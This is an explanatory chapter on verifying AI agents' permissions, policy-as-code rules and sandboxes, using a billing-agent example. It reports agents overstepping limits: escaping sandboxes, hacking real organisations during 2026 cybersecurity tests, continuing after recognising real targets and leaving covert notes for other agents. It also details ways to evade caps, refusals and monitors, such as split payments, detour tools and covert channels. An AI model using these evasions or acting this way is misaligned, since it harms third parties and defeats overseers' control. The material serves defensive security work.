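Security engineers call the loader a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority to do what someone else wants. Under the policy, the loader's request is valid because the loader is allowed to change the rates, regardless of who chose the new figures. The operating system of the Honeywell machine in Anderson's study had a similar weakness.

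The owner can include deputies in a reachability check by adding a rule that counts a program's permission as the agent's if the agent controls how the program uses it. An agent that can write to the folder then counts as having permission to change the rates, and the search finds the path.

To close the path, the loader has to check where its instructions came from. It could accept only files digitally signed by the accountant, which works as long as the agent cannot use the signing key. Alternatively, the deputy could act with the permissions of whoever made the request, so the agent gains no extra access by asking it.

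The agent becomes a confused deputy when a customer's email contains a prompt injection. Its permissions then limit the possible damage, which is a reason to keep them few even if the agent never tries to get around its restrictions.

### Two agents and one signature each

*Separation of duty* is a rule that no principal can complete a sensitive action alone. At the billing company, one principal might prepare a payment and another approve it. When the principals are two employees, the rule works because a thief would need an accomplice, who might refuse or report the attempt.

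Snyder calls the number of subjects that must act for a right to change hands the *conspiracy*, and gives a method for finding its minimum. If the minimum for a payment is two, no identity can make the payment alone. The number doesn't measure how hard it is to get two identities to cooperate, which might take only one sentence if they are AI agents that can exchange messages.

Both agents may simply be trying to get suppliers paid on time, and the approving agent may accept the other's explanation for an unusual amount. If both run on the same AI model, they may also make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

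A single-state check can confirm that the preparer and the approver are different identities, but not that two independent parties decide. An agent that may create identities could satisfy the rule by starting a helper that acts on its behalf and giving it the right to approve payments.

The owner can test for cooperation by starting the reachability search with one attacker who holds both agents' permissions. Shevrin and Margalit's model allows this because the attacker can start with several identities. If this attacker can make a payment, the guarantee depends on the agents not cooperating, and the owner should state this assumption. For irreversible payments, the second approval should come from a person who has compared the payment with the original order. The agents must not be able to act as that person or change the order.

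### A procedure for the owner

The owner can combine these checks into a loop:

1. **List the rights that change rights.** These include editing policies and membership lists, acting as another identity, reading its credentials, creating identities and removing prohibitions. The list should also include control over any program with more authority than the agent, whether through its code, its settings or the files it reads.
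2. **Compute what the agent can reach.** Start with the agent's own rights and those of every identity it can act as. Add every right that these make available, and repeat until nothing new appears. Assume that the agent has already removed every prohibition it could remove. With 50 identities, 200 resources and five kinds of right, there are at most 50,000 entries to add, so the process has to end. If the agent can create identities, either withdraw that right or include a fixed number of new identities and enforce the limit.
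3. **Remove or freeze the rights that lead to the forbidden effect.** Freezing a right means that only someone outside the agent's reach can use it, and that the system checks each proposed change before applying it.
4. **Repeat from the first step.** Closing one path often leaves another open, and a repair can introduce new rights of its own.

The second step may report paths that don't work in practice, because it assumes the agent can keep everything it gains. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker on AWS may have to give up one permission to obtain another. For a guarantee, overestimating the agent's reach is safer than underestimating it.

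At the billing company, the first pass shows that the agent can edit the loader's list, so the owner withdraws that right. The second pass shows that the agent can still edit the list by acting as the test runner, so the owner withdraws the test runner's right too. The third pass reveals the shared folder, and the loader starts to require the accountant's signature. The fourth pass reveals nothing more. The agent can no longer change any permission on which the rates depend, so a single-state check now covers everything the agent can do through the listed permissions and deputies. The accountant can still edit all four lists, so the owner should state in the guarantee that it relies on the accountant not adding the agent to the loader's list.

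## Checking rules written as policy-as-code

A check of permissions can show who may pay suppliers, but it usually doesn't cover how much they may pay, how often or under what conditions. Companies write limits of that kind as *policy-as-code*, rules in a language that a program evaluates automatically for each request. Suppose the billing company lets its agent pay suppliers, with a limit of $10,000 per payment and no payments to suspended suppliers. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, the rules could look like this:

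```
permit (principal == Agent::"billing", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 10000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.suspended };
```

A Cedar request consists of a principal, an action, a resource (here, the supplier) and a context, which holds other facts such as the amount. As in AWS policies, a matching *forbid* rule overrides any *permit* rule, and Cedar refuses a request that no *permit* rule matches.

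Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. If a supplier's record has no *suspended* field, the second rule causes an error, so Cedar skips it and the payment goes through. To catch such mistakes in advance, Cedar's validator compares the rules with a *schema*, a list of the types and fields that requests may contain.

Open Policy Agent is a more general engine. Its rules are written in Rego, which *Cedar* (2024) describes as a popular authorization language based on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. The calling program sends a structured description of the request, and the engine evaluates the rules against it and returns an answer. Whoever writes a Rego policy decides how permissions and prohibitions combine, so a reviewer has to check each policy to see whether a prohibition always overrides a permission. Both engines only return a decision, and the calling program has to enforce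 it.

### What Cedar's proofs cover

The claim "The agent cannot make a payment of more than $10,000" holds only if the engine applies the rules correctly, every payment reaches the engine, and the rules match what the owner meant.

Cedar's machine-checked proofs support the claim about the engine. Its developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved properties of the model, such as that a matching *forbid* rule always wins. The engine that companies run is a separate program written in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers connect the two by testing, partly by giving both the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Their tests uncovered 21 bugs in various Cedar components. This is unusually good evidence, but the Rust engine could still depart from the model on an input that no test produced.

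*Cedar* also describes a validator and a compiler, both proved correct. The compiler translates rules into logical formulas, so a solver can compare two sets of rules on every possible request, much as Zelkova does for AWS policies.

These proofs don't show that the rules are right or that every payment reaches the policy engine. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email and so stops using the email tool that the rules govern.

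A rule can match its author's intention only while the agent behaves as expected. This happens when the rule names a path but the author cares about an effect, when the engine evaluates each request separately, when the agent can write the data the rule depends on, or when the agent can edit the rule or its exceptions.

### Rules about paths and rules about effects

Most rules for coding agents seem to block particular ways of reaching a result rather than the result itself. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) collected public policy files for one such agent, Gemini CLI. Of the 468 rules that refused shell commands, 437 matched the beginning of a command or a pattern in it. Such a rule covers the commands its author thought of. An agent can put a file in a folder by moving, copying or rewriting it, so a rule against moving it leaves the other two ways open.

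Lian and colleagues propose a stricter goal, *effect-level denial*. Once the system has refused an effect, no later action in the session may produce that effect by any path. For example, refusing to move a customer list into a shared folder also rules out copying it there.

An agent that has learned to recover from faults is badly prepared for refusals. It should switch to another tool when one breaks, but stop and tell the user when the system refuses to allow an action's effect. In all three agent products whose code Lian and colleagues examined, the model received refusals in the same form as tool errors, and only the wording differed. They also point to a benchmark of recovery from tool failures that includes access errors and counts switching to an equivalent tool as correct. An agent trained to do well on such tests would learn to work around refusals.

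Lian and colleagues found that most of the models they tested usually respected a plain refusal. But when the message also contained recovery advice, the kind developers write for faults, these models often produced the refused effect another way.

The program that runs the agent can distinguish its own refusals from tool failures and treat them differently. Lian and colleagues removed recovery advice from refusals only and kept a record of refused effects. With these changes, no refused high-risk effect occurred in their tests on four models, and agents still recovered from 82% of genuine faults, compared with 83% without the defence. However, each scenario in their main study had only one alternative tool. On a working computer, recognising every action that would produce a refused effect is much harder.

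A monitor can avoid listing paths by observing what an action does before making the result permanent. The monitor Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules allow all of these actions, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

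Tether also labels files and carries the labels along when data moves. In the researchers' example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory over the report also gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. A rule based only on the command would have to allow both uploads or refuse both.

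Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents, using one set of rules and adjusting only the labels and lists of permitted resources for each task. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that reviewed the same commands using its default rules, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones.

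The perfect score is evidence about agents that do not adapt, because the recorded agents chose their actions without encountering Tether. It also covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and the researchers had refined their rules on benchmark recordings. Of the runs they excluded but could replay, 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other would have required judging content, such as whether a change to a file the agent was allowed to edit was malicious.

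In a smaller test, Sistla and colleagues told an agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they repaired the gaps it had found. This test is better evidence about an agent that searches for ways around the monitor, although it still excluded actions that Tether could not trace.

### Eleven payments under the limit

The billing company's limit of $10,000 works well against accidents. If somebody types $99,000 instead of $9,900, Cedar rejects the payment. But suppose the agent has to settle a bill for $108,900. Cedar rejects the full amount, so the agent pays the whole bill in eleven payments of $9,900, each of which complies with the rule.

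Kaptein and colleagues describe the same problem in the handling of information. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but emailing an outsider after reading confidential records may be a leak. Ordinary access control can forbid either action altogether, but it usually cannot allow or forbid the second depending on whether the first has happened. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

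To limit the total, the owner needs a rule that takes earlier payments into account. Ray uses a cap on the total that an agent may send to one recipient in a day. Let *s* be the amount already paid to a supplier today and *v* the amount of the new payment. With a daily cap of $20,000 per supplier, the engine allows the payment only if

*s* + *v* ≤ 20,000.

After two payments of $9,900, *s* is $19,800. A third would bring the total to $29,700, so the engine refuses it. The agent can still divide the money in other ways:

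| How the agent divides the payments | Amount that gets through |
|---|---|
| One supplier, one day | $19,800 |
| One supplier, just before and just after midnight | $39,600 within minutes |
| One supplier, over six days | $108,900 |
| Six suppliers, one day | $108,900 |

Counting spending over any 24 hours instead of a calendar day stops the agent from spending up to the limit just before midnight and again just after. A cap across all suppliers, say $50,000 in any 24 hours, stops it from getting around the limit by splitting its spending among them. The agent can still spend up to the cap every 24 hours, so the possible loss also depends on how long it takes somebody to notice. If nobody is there to notice for five days, the loss could reach about $250,000.

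The total must also include every way that money can leave. If customer refunds go through another tool, the cap on payments doesn't cover them. With a cap per supplier, a supplier listed twice in the records gets two allowances.

Timing can also make the check on the sum fail. Suppose *s* is $9,900 and two requests for $9,900 arrive together. If the engine checks both before *s* is updated, each appears to bring the total to $19,800, and both pass. The program that keeps the total must therefore reserve the money for one payment before the engine checks the next.

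Cedar is stateless by design, so it doesn't remember earlier requests (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*). The company's own software must store *s* and supply it as part of the context, which adds that software to the trusted computing base.

Other engines track the history themselves. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system whose policies specify permitted sequences of tool calls. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The policy can require the agent to list last week's transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

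To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. For each of the attacker's goals, they asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve it, and they counted every check by an AI judge as passed. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray also used, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 62 to 85% of attacks, and the list ruled out 22 to 35%.

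This analysis is more relevant evidence about an agent that searches than a replay of recorded attacks, because it covers everything the agent could do under the policy. It isn't a proof, since where simple checks didn't settle a case, the researchers relied on a search by another AI agent and their own judgement, which could have missed a sequence of actions. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of content, usually a message or file the agent was allowed to write.

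On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien finished only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

When Sapien refuses a call, it shows the agent the code of the check that failed. This doesn't weaken the deterministic checks, because their guarantee never depended on secrecy. It matters more for the checks that use an AI judge, because the agent can reword a message until one version passes.

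### Facts and rules that the agent can change

The rule against paying suspended suppliers depends on the *suspended* field. If the agent also maintains the supplier records, it can clear the field and then make the payment. It may have a plausible reason for clearing it, such as an invoice that appears to settle the dispute. The policy engine still evaluates the rule correctly, but the rule no longer restricts the agent.

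The engine must also receive the amount from the instruction that the bank will carry out. Otherwise, the agent could report $900 to the engine and separately send the bank an instruction for $9,900, and the engine would check the wrong amount.

A rule's owner should list who can write each fact the rule uses, including anyone who can influence a program that writes it. Ray's daily cap takes the date from a trusted clock so that the agent can't change it. If the agent can write one of the facts, the owner can move it out of the agent's reach or state that the guarantee holds only if the agent leaves it alone.

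The agent may also be able to edit the rules, which are often stored in the same repository as the code it works on. A reachability check can show whether it has that access. In Cedar, an agent that can only add *permit* rules cannot override an existing prohibition, but it can allow itself anything that was refused only because no rule permitted it. An agent that can only add *forbid* rules gains no access, but it can block other people's work.

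Exceptions are easier to overlook. Suppose a rule forbids payments above $10,000 unless a manager has approved them. If the agent can record an approval, it can lift the prohibition without changing the rule.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents write some of their own rules. An agent often knows details that the owner left out, such as which command runs a project's tests, so it can turn "run the tests before saving a new version" into a precise rule. Rules that were in place before the agent started take priority, and the agent can add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken those rules. ActPlane also rejects an addition that would create a label satisfying an exception in one of them.

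Zheng and colleagues claim that the inherited rules should hold even if an attacker controls the agent, but that the agent's own rules help only an agent that tries to comply and sometimes makes mistakes.

ActPlane enforces both kinds in the kernel, so they also apply to programs and scripts that the agent starts. For 361 tasks with safety risks, the researchers had another agent write rules from the task descriptions and loaded them in advance. ActPlane stopped 78 (74%) of the 106 unsafe actions that agents carried out without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In speed tests, it slowed work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

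Rules about paths remain weak even when the kernel enforces them. A rule that names one program doesn't cover another that does the same job. ActPlane can still detect the other program's file changes and network connections, so a rule about those would cover both programs. Some of the 28 unsafe actions that got through happened inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane couldn't monitor them.

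Zheng and colleagues also measured the value of explaining a refusal. In 114 prepared runs that led towards a violation, agents ended up complying in 86 when ActPlane's refusals included an explanation of the rule and in 27 when the same engine gave bare refusals. This is compatible with the advice to keep recovery hints out of refusals, because a hint written for a fault offers the agent another route to an effect that is still forbidden, whereas "Run the tests first" explains how to make the action acceptable. A useful refusal states the condition that would make the effect acceptable or, if there is none, that the effect itself is forbidden.

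### What a monitor can enforce

No monitor of this kind can enforce every requirement, however carefully its rules are written. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*, which are requirements whose every violation can be recognised at some finite point in the run. A spending cap is a safety property because the violation occurs when a payment exceeds the cap. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not one, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later.

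Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied monitors called *edit automata*, which can also hold actions back and release them afterwards. An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation requirement by holding each payment until its confirmation appears. A gate that must allow or refuse each payment at once cannot enforce it, because it might allow a payment that is never confirmed and cannot be reversed, or refuse one that would have been confirmed.

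Ray gives an exact description of what such a gate can enforce. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can meet both conditions for a given policy if and only if

1. the policy is a safety property that allows at least one run, and
2. the gate can always tell, from the actions so far and the facts supplied to it, whether the run is still acceptable.

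The gate then blocks exactly the actions that would make the run unacceptable. To enforce the daily cap, it needs the date and a running total for each supplier.

This result holds for every sequence of actions that an agent might propose, so it holds even if the agent adapts. However, the theorem assumes that the supplied facts are correct. A program can add up payments reliably, but an AI model usually decides whether an email contains personal data, and it is sometimes wrong. The guarantee then depends on how often the model is wrong when an agent is looking for its errors. The theorem also covers only effects that are visible to the gate, so it doesn't cover a payment made through a tool outside the gate.

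Ray also asks whether software can analyse a set of rules in advance, first to determine whether the rules could ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this if the totals in the rules only rise, as with daily caps, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. If the rules use two totals that can also fall, and can test whether each has reached zero, no algorithm can answer the question for every set of rules. A cap that restores part of the allowance after each refund uses a total that can fall. The owner can avoid this by leaving refunds out of the sum and starting a new total each day.

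### Rules written by a language model

Many owners now have a language model translate their instructions into rules. Software can easily check whether the rules are well formed, but it can't check their meaning without something to compare them with.

Mondl and colleagues have one model write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's own tools then check the rules for errors in form, conflicts and rules that have no effect, while another model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The writing and checking repeat until the rules are good enough.

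The test used recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of the written policy's 88 rules by hand. In ordinary tasks, the generated Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record, depending on the tools the agent had. The rules therefore cover a lot, but a rule against all changes would have scored 100%. The study did not measure whether agents could still do their work. Because the runs were recorded, the agents also could not respond to a refusal, for example by asking for the confirmation that one of the rules required.

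In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) fix the intended meaning of a policy before a model writes it. Their system breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a person or another model reviews and approves each one. From these conditions, it calculates *floors*, sets of requests that the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what the policy may allow. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's compiler and a solver check it against these bounds for every possible request. If the policy allows too much, the solver produces an example, and the model tries again.

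Vatsa and colleagues' main example is a music-sharing app in which band members may download any track from a new album. One way to express this is to give each user a role and allow downloads by anyone whose role is "band member", but that would let members of every other band download the tracks too. They note that no later check could reveal this mistake, because every check would use the same definition of a band member, so the reviewer has to catch it at the start.

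In a test on 200 requirements with known correct policies, the system produced an equivalent policy for 178. The same model working directly from the requirements did so for 132. The system returned a policy for 197 of the requirements, so 19 policies passed its checks but allowed the wrong set of requests. In each of those cases, the solver had compared the policy with a target that didn't match the requirement.

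The checks also don't cover actions that are missing from the requirements. Cedar denies these by default, but if the model adds a rule that permits one, nothing in the calculated target rejects it. The owner should therefore add a ceiling that forbids every action not on an approved list.

Limits over time need particular attention because the system's dedicated check for a rate limit confirms only that the condition includes the counter and the threshold. Suppose a model writes the billing company's cap as *s* ≤ 20,000 instead of *s* + *v* ≤ 20,000, a difference a reviewer could easily miss. The condition passes the check, but when the total *s* is $19,800, it allows another payment of $9,900.

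The owner can catch this mistake by using the solver to check whether the rules permit any request for which *s* + *v* is more than 20,000. This check covers all amounts at once. It doesn't show that the company's software adds every payment to *s*, so the owner has to test that separately, for instance by sending eleven payments of $9,900 from a test account, some at the same moment.

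## Checking a sandbox

A policy engine can refuse only the requests that reach it. To stop the agent from bypassing the engine to pay suppliers or send out customer data, the billing company can run the agent in a sandbox, where its programs can use only certain files, services and network addresses. The company would then like to claim that nothing leaves the sandbox except through approved channels. To check this, it has to find out which resources the agent still shares with the outside world, and whether anything besides the agent's own restraint prevents it from using each one as an unapproved channel.

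### What each boundary leaves shared

The weakest common boundary surrounds a *process*, a single running program. The kernel gives each process its own memory, but a process can normally use every file and network connection available to the account that started it. A *container* is a group of processes with its own view of the files, processes and network. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, while a program called the hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. A physically separate machine has its own hardware as well.

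| Boundary | What it separates | What both sides still share | What must have no exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | The kernel, and files and connections open to the same account | The kernel and the account's permissions |
| Container | Also the view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | The kernel and the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | Also the kernel | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the processor |
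| Separate machine | Also the hardware | Networks, storage media and people | Whatever carries data between the machines |

A flaw in the kernel can let an agent out of a container. In a virtual machine, an agent that takes over its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. But apart from a few small kernels with machine-checked proofs, kernels and hypervisors have not been proven free of such flaws.

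The table leaves out the services that the owner deliberately lets the agent use, which often matter more. Suppose the billing agent can install software packages from a company server, which fetches them from the internet. Moving the agent from a container to a virtual machine would not fix a flaw in the server. Because the server accepts requests from the agent and has an internet connection, it is part of the boundary, even if its operators consider it a convenience.

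### Channels that nobody declared

Lampson showed in 1973 that a list of approved outputs doesn't determine what information can get out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can forbid the program to write permanent files or send messages, but the owner has to receive a bill for its use, and the program can encode data in the bill.

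The billing company has the same problem if its agent can choose the last two digits of each invoice total without anyone noticing. Each invoice can then carry one of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits, so the agent could leak a 256-bit secret key in 39 invoices, all sent through an approved channel.

Lampson called the bill a *legitimate* channel. He used *covert channel* for one that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is. Security engineers now usually divide covert channels into two kinds. In a *storage channel*, one program changes something that another can look up, such as whether a file is locked. In a *timing channel*, one program changes how long something takes, and another measures the delay.

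Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels, which he accepted could take a lot of resources. It takes fairly few for the invoices. A separate program can calculate each total from the order and the approved rates, so the agent no longer chooses any digits.

Another option is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. A slow leak may therefore be acceptable for a large database but disastrous for a password.

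Agents can also use undeclared channels to reach each other. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes how, in May, agents in separate training runs began leaving notes for one another in the service they used to install packages. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which happened to erase the notes, but on 8 July agents found another part of it that could hold messages.

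### Enforced, configured or only stated

An owner who reports that "the agent has no internet access" could mean any of these:

- *Enforced.* A component that the agent cannot change refuses the connection.
- *Configured.* Somebody chose settings that should make such a component refuse, but nobody has checked that it does.
- *Stated.* The agent's instructions say that it has no access, or that it must not use it.

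*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own computers. The agents' instruction files usually contained security guidance, but the model could disregard it because of something it read later. All four agents also had a file access control, but it ran with the same privileges as the code that processed their input, so an attacker who took over that code might be able to take over the access control too.

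Instructions can still make an agent much less likely to look for a way out, and some instructions did so in CircumEval's tests with a locked file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one test, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

A false statement about a sandbox's boundary can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the first wording still applies, but the second is false, and an agent that believes it may mistake a real company's website for part of a simulation.

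### No way out, or none found so far

The claim "There is no way out of this sandbox" covers everything an agent could try. To support it, the owner must either prove it or physically remove the way out, as with a computer that has no network hardware. For nearly all sandboxes, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has found a way out with reasonable effort.

Encryption also depends on the difficulty of a search, but cryptographers can calculate how long it would take to guess a 256-bit key, and it is far longer than any attacker has. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a flaw in a sandbox until somebody finds one, and reusing that flaw takes very little effort.

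Suppose a searcher costs *c* dollars an hour and finds a way out of the sandbox once every *T* hours on average. The expected cost of finding one is then *c* × *T*. A human expert who charges $200 an hour and needs 1,000 hours would cost $200,000. An AI agent that takes twice as long but costs $10 an hour would cost $20,000. If the next model works twice as fast at half the hourly price, the cost falls to $5,000, although the sandbox hasn't changed. A thousand copies of that model working in parallel could find a way out in about an hour.

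The amount of searching matters too. If testers spend 500 hours on a sandbox and find nothing, that is still compatible with an average of one success every 167 hours, since at that rate the chance of finding nothing in 500 hours is about 5%. A company that then runs 1,000 agents for ten hours each allows up to 10,000 hours of searching, enough for about 60 successes at that rate, even if the agents are no more skilled than the testers. The weaker claim should therefore specify who searched, for how long and when.

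The dates in OpenAI's technical report give an idea of how quickly agents can now find flaws. An agent tried to reach the internet through the package service on 8 May and failed, but others succeeded by 26 May. In late June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the service. OpenAI blocked that route on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw. The next day, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test environment.

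This search had a head start because the main model had trained while the earlier routes were open. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards, and it reported in its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) that the models used a "substantial" amount of computing to find a way out. But an owner could not have relied on such a search taking months. In April, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted sandbox, and the model succeeded.

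An owner can also accidentally make agents probe a sandbox more by giving them tasks they cannot finish, which provide both a reason to probe and plenty of time to do it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in a test called ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to probe the sandbox.

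### The incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents' task was typically to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To measure the models' full ability, the testers had turned off safeguards that normally block such attacks. The boundaries they relied on differed:

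| Test | Boundary assumed | Was it enforced? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own environment | No internet, except for packages through a shared service | Yes, but the service had flaws | Capability, together with weak points in the set-up |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular, a testing company | No internet | No, the connection was open | Misconfiguration |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents act only against the simulated network | No, the internet was open on purpose | Reliance on the models' restraint |

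OpenAI's case is the only one in which agents had to get past an enforced boundary to reach the internet. In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", and it later said it had tested and validated the sandbox. The network controls blocked direct connections, including one from an agent that had already taken control of its virtual machine, but that agent then got around them through the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

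OpenAI attributes the escape mainly to the models' ability to find and combine unknown flaws. The dates support this, but its technical report also describes more ordinary weaknesses. Many workloads shared a credential for the package service. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and on 27 June on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the earlier warnings.

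The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Anthropic had said in its instructions there was no internet access, but the environment, run by Irregular, had an open connection. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's case and called it closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' aims or judgement).

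An open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some of them continued. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about another target. At the end of August, Anthropic added two alignment failures to its explanation: models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

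Two further disclosures concerned the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target in the test. Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August, and a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a Meta model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems.

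Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says these disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, so they should not count as three independent failures of containment. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model's capability, because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it.

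Meta attributes the error to Irregular, while Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Anthropic says that each side could have checked the connection before the tests began and that neither did.

A letter to Meta from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) refers to models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access across several sandboxes. That describes OpenAI's incident well, but at Irregular the internet connection already existed. The two incidents need different remedies because a stronger virtual machine would not have closed Irregular's connection, and correct network settings alone would not have removed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

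The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

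None of the agents tried to escape the virtual machines that AISI had used to protect its own systems, so the incident is not evidence that the virtual machines could have held them. The scope of the exercise was the boundary that failed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable.

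In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty descriptions were not the only cause. The virtual machines could not keep the runs independent because the agents shared the internet. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

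About one in 12 of AISI's runs involved an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. These figures are weak evidence of which set-up was safer, because AISI repeated one difficult challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic's total covers a large and varied collection of tests.

### Checking the billing agent's sandbox

The billing company should first list every interface, meaning anything that accepts input from the agent or that the agent can read. For each one, it should work out what the interface can reach and who else can see what the agent does to it. The list should include the package server, shared folders, logs and the connection to the AI model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, everything the agent reads may leave through that last connection. Under Anthropic's guidance for cybersecurity tests, this is the only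 outside connection allowed by default, and its access keys stay outside the sandbox.

Next, the company should test the configuration from inside. It can launch a small program exactly as it would launch the agent, and have that program try to contact an outside machine that the company controls. The company then checks both the sandbox and the outside machine, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing arrived. Anthropic's guidance requires checking the configuration before every evaluation, which also catches settings changed since the last one. Irregular also plans to recheck its fictional company names, since somebody may register a matching web address at any time.

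This test finds routes out that were left open, but not unknown flaws. To look for such flaws, Anthropic asks testers to have the model examine the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the attempt closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. OpenAI is automating tests of its own containment so they can run continually.

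The company should also remove whatever the task doesn't need. If the billing agent always uses the same twenty packages, the company can install them in advance and disconnect the package server. OpenAI removed its package service from the affected research environment after the incident. The agent's credentials should work only for its own job, and agents that are meant to work independently should not be able to write to the same place. In its guidance, Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that a task is solvable. The billing agent will sometimes get an invoice it cannot complete, so it should similarly have a way to stop and report the problem.

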